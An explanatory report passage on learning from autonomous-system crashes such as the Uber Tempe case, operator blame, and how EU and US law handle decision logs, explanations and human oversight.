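A team can learn from an incident without anyone repairing the machine, and engineers can repair the machine without the team learning anything. After the Tempe crash, Uber did both. It brought back a second operator, whom it had removed about five months before the crash, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Its engineers also changed the software:

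- It keeps an object's past positions when the classification changes.
- It allows for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer delays emergency braking, and it brakes hard even if that can only reduce the force of a collision.
- Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, stays on.

The first two changes address faults that investigators could hardly have found without the log. Uber replayed the crash in simulation with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These were the companies' own simulations, and Volvo's assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the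 encounter on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

A repaired system has to pass a test based on the original crash, but passing shows only that the engineers fixed that case. They also have to check that the repair has not caused new faults. Uber reported that removing the delay had not led to more unnecessary hard braking, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph before.

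### Fewer incidents

None of this shows that serious incidents became rarer. After the Tempe crash, Uber tested on a slower, shorter route, so its later record can't be compared with the 37 crashes and incidents its cars had in automated mode in the 18 months before the crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they respond to a collision, but GM stopped funding its robotaxis about a year later, before they had a long record with the new software.

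Serious incidents are also too rare for most organisations to measure an improvement. Suppose a hospital averages four robot incidents a year, starts holding reviews, and has two the next year. Even if the reviews had no effect, it would have two or fewer in about one year out of four. Over five years, it would expect 20 incidents, and the probability of having ten or fewer by chance would be only about 1%. But by then the hospital would probably have changed its robots, software and staff, which could also explain the drop.

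Organisations also tend to introduce reviews after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better anyway. But staff who have seen reviews lead to repairs may report more incidents, so the total rises even as the wards become safer. A hospital can avoid some of these problems by counting common warning signs that the log records automatically, such as how often a robot blocks a corridor or an operator takes more than 20 seconds to open an urgent message. It could also start reviews on half its wards, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest.

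## Who answers for a decision, and what does the law require to be explained and recorded?

The NTSB explained the Tempe crash without assigning blame, but prosecutors had to decide whom to charge. In 2019 they found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

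Accountability is a duty to account for one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. An autonomous system can supply facts for the account but cannot bear the consequences, so a person or an organisation has to answer for it. Omeiza and Kunze point out that a self-driving car's perception, planning and control depend on many contributors, which can easily leave no one taking responsibility.

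### Blame on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest operator usually gets the blame. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her view, the operator takes the blame even if he or she had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and its makers.

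One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators believed a relief valve had closed because an indicator light had gone out. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a crew with little practice flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft.

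These cases show that operators can absorb blame in this way, but not how often they do. In an experiment by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), people read about crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When both had made a mistake, people blamed the human more, which gives Elish's argument some support. But people did blame the machine when only the machine had made a mistake, so the tendency was weaker than the argument might suggest.

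The Tempe crash fits the argument only in part. Vasquez could have reacted in time if she had been paying attention, but Uber's staffing and software had made a lapse more dangerous. She was the only one to face a criminal penalty.

The log can support the account of an operator in this position if it shows that the display gave a false reason, or gave the right one too late. But if it shows a correct warning that she did not follow, a lawyer can argue that she knew of the problem. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested this second possibility by asking members of the public to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed.

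| What jurors heard about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI detected the bleed | 73% |

Jurors were less likely to side with the patient in the third case if they also learned how often the AI's alarms were false. An operator's defence may therefore depend on records of the AI's other alarms. A nurse who ignored a correct sepsis alert looks less careless if the court also sees the 30 false alerts from the same week.

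Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that explanations are much use to a system's operators. He argues that they mainly help designers and troubleshooters, while a soldier needs to predict when a weapon will fail and can learn this in training. He also warns that an explainable system may seem more reliable than it is. His argument is philosophical and concerns weapons, but it is also relevant to who gets blamed in other settings. If a hospital buys a system because it explains its decisions, but doesn't train nurses to recognize its failures, the explanations mostly add to the evidence that the nurses were warned.

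### When the log watches the staff

A log can clear an operator of blame, but managers can also use it to discipline her or rank her by speed. Staff may therefore reasonably object to a recorder even if their employer bought it to investigate accidents.

Aviation has a partial answer, which is to protect people who report their own mistakes. In the United States, NASA collects pilots' reports and removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, although accidents and crimes do not qualify. Denmark introduced confidential, penalty-free reporting for aviation in 2001. Its air traffic service received about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. This increase in reporting does not show that flying became safer.

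Routine analysis of flight-recorder data is a closer parallel to decision logs than reports are, because a person chooses to write a report. US airlines can share this data with the regulator, which is not allowed to use it to punish them or their employees except for criminal or deliberate acts.

Legal protection is less consistent in medicine. Since 2004, Danish law has shielded health workers who report their own errors. A 2005 US law keeps analyses that hospitals prepare for approved safety organisations out of most court cases, but it does not cover original records such as the patient's chart. A decision log would probably count as an original record, so a hospital could promise not to discipline staff over its contents but could not promise to keep it from a court.

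A workable rule would let the safety team read any log and let managers see one only after someone independent has found signs of recklessness. The EU's AI Act does not require this, but it does require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a clause that lets member states give workers stronger protection. Germany already does so by giving works councils a say over any technical device that can monitor employees' conduct or performance.

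### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers, and from when

Most of the duties described below apply only to "high-risk" systems. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July. Its stated reasons include delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
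|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as picking faces out of a crowd, assessing visa applicants, detecting people at a border, ranking emergency calls and triaging emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products listed in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, probably including hospital delivery robots and firefighting robots | Separate machinery rules, due to apply by 2 August 2028 |

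The Omnibus moved machinery out of Section A, although the National Law Review groups it with medical devices. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. The list of the Act's provisions that they must reflect covers logging, instructions, oversight and incident reports, but not the duties of the organisation that uses the machine. A hospital could therefore buy a delivery robot that keeps excellent logs but have no duty under these provisions to preserve them.

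Two of the systems discussed earlier are mostly outside the scheme. A passport gate that only checks whether a traveller matches her own passport does not count as remote biometric identification. Drones come mainly under aviation law, and the EU's main aviation regulation generally exempts state firefighting flights.

A system already on the market when the rules take effect has to comply only if its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same product model, so a company could sell new units of an unchanged medical device for years after August 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and AI components of the EU's large border databases must comply by the end of 2030.

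### Logging and instructions: Articles 12, 13 and 19

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record automatically, throughout its life, events that help to identify risks, monitor the product after sale and monitor its operation. As the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes, the Act does not specify which data to record, so that depends largely on the technical standards.

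Only remote biometric identification has a minimum list of what logs must record. The list has the same four items as the European draft standard mentioned earlier: the period of use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. These items are better suited to investigating false matches than missed ones. If a camera fails to recognise a wanted person, the minimum log shows that the system was on but need not contain the person's image.

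Article 19 requires the provider (usually the manufacturer) to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the text). Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period. A refused visa applicant may take longer than six months to reach a court, and would then have to argue that the purpose of a visa system calls for keeping logs longer.

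Article 13 covers information for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers*, the system must operate transparently enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links several of the required instructions to explanation techniques. However, the clauses on explaining an output apply only "where applicable", so a provider can argue that a system needs clear instructions but no explanation of individual outputs. Article 13 also does not expressly require an explanation to be faithful.

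### Human oversight: Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
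- stop it safely.

The second item is the weakest because awareness of automation bias may change little. Asking people to be careful did not help in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment. A provider could also claim to have met this item by putting a warning about automation bias in the manual.

For remote biometric identification, the law also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose an officer wrongly confirms 20 of every 100 false matches. A second officer who is equally careful and makes unrelated mistakes would wrongly confirm only about four of those 20, while one who simply follows the first would confirm all 20. The real number would probably fall in between, because both officers are likely to find the same lookalikes difficult.

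The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act's introductory note, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, attributes the exception to the "specificities" of those areas. The same note says the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be enough for the system to log the two confirmations automatically. The exception therefore seems to save border agencies little work, even though a false match there can lead to someone's detention. Where it applies, the log may also contain less information about who checked, because the duty to record verifiers refers back to the two-person rule.

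### Deployers' duties: Article 26

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so if a recorder overwrites its log after a few days, the deployer would need to save a copy first. If the logs are on the supplier's servers, the deployer may not control them, so a hospital should secure access in its contract.

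These duties can protect an operator, because the failure was partly her employer's if she had no training or no power to stop the system. But they also provide a standard for judging her. According to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, how closely a person followed the instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. An instruction to "verify every alert" would make almost any nurse on a busy ward look negligent. Before accepting instructions, hospitals should test whether staff can follow them in the time they have.

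### Incidents and explanations: Articles 73 and 86

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. They normally have 15 days from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that authorities may order measures such as a recall within seven days of the report.

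For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so if a closed-loop insulin system kills a patient, the manufacturer reports the death under the existing device rules.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on an Annex III system's output has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A student refused a visa could learn that a risk indicator had contributed, which applicants to Canada had difficulty finding out about Chinook. But she could learn the system's role without learning why it produced its output, and other laws can restrict the right. Patients have no such right over a medical device unless its use also appears in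 Annex III.

AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 matters only where the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not already give a right to an explanation. The GDPR right mainly concerns fully automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's highest court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. Article 86 could be more useful to travellers because it also covers decisions an officer makes with a system's help.

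The Omnibus postponed part of the Act, but not these two articles. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date stayed the same, so both have applied since 2 August 2026. However, they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until 2027 or 2028, so it is doubtful that anyone can enforce the two articles before then.

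### The American rules

The United States has no equivalent general law. For hospitals, the most relevant test comes from a 2016 statute that exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional and let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them. It may not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.

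A program that matches a patient's record to published treatment guidelines and shows the relevant passage could avoid being classed as a medical device. A program that reads X-rays is a device however well it explains its results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, partly because a clinician in an emergency may have no time to review the basis for the alarm. The FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026, allowing some software to offer a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate.

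The EU requires explanation in addition to its other requirements, whereas in the United States an adequate explanation can exempt a product from FDA review. A weakness of the US test is that it requires only that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians often followed a model even when they could see that it was using body fat to diagnose heart failure. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would also give the clinician the wrong basis to review.

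Federal agencies, including Customs and Border Protection (CBP), follow a White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its impact. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing. An agency can also argue that a system is not high-impact because its output was only one factor among several, much as the Home Office maintains that its tool only suggests which case to open.

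### Who may see the logs

| | EU AI Act | FDA-regulated devices | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities | National regulators can demand logs from providers | FDA inspectors can examine manufacturers' incident files | The White House budget office can ask for proof of compliance |
| The affected person | An explanation, but not the log | Her medical record, which may not include the log | An appeal, and sometimes her own file |
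| The operator | No specific right | No specific right | No specific right |

In the EU, the regulator for border systems is normally a data protection authority or a body with similar independence. Equality bodies and other organisations that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the regulator, which must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary. Police forces may withhold sensitive operational data from some reports. In the United States, the Privacy Act gives only citizens and permanent residents access to their personal files, so most foreign travellers must use freedom-of-information requests. Patients who sue can ask a court to order disclosure.

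Operators are worst served in all three. A European operator can request her personal data under the GDPR, but that data may not include what the system did or what the screen showed. Since the log may be her best defence, an employer should give her a copy of the relevant part before asking her to explain her actions.

### Do these duties change practice?

Nobody can yet measure the effect of the EU's main duties, because they do not yet apply. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies requiring human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. He warns that requiring oversight can legitimise a faulty system and shift the blame to its operators, which is close to Elish's argument.

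A duty to publish may achieve little if nobody enforces it. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish audits of certain automated hiring tools. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, or may have decided the law did not cover theirs, but outsiders could not tell which. The AI Act allows larger fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching most of the duties described here, but each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

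At the US border, *WIRED* reported in January 2026 that CBP and the immigration enforcement agency ICE had both listed a face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, as high-impact and already in use. ICE had not finished assessing the app's impact. This was not necessarily a breach, because agencies had until April to document that they met the requirements. The memorandum did at least lead the agencies to disclose that the app was in use before ICE had finished its assessment.

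How regulators test for compliance will also matter. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. With a checklist, a regulator can confirm that a system has a stop button and its operator attended a course. To find out whether the operator would press the button in time, the regulator would have to give her a realistic shift that includes some wrong decisions by the system and count how many she stops.
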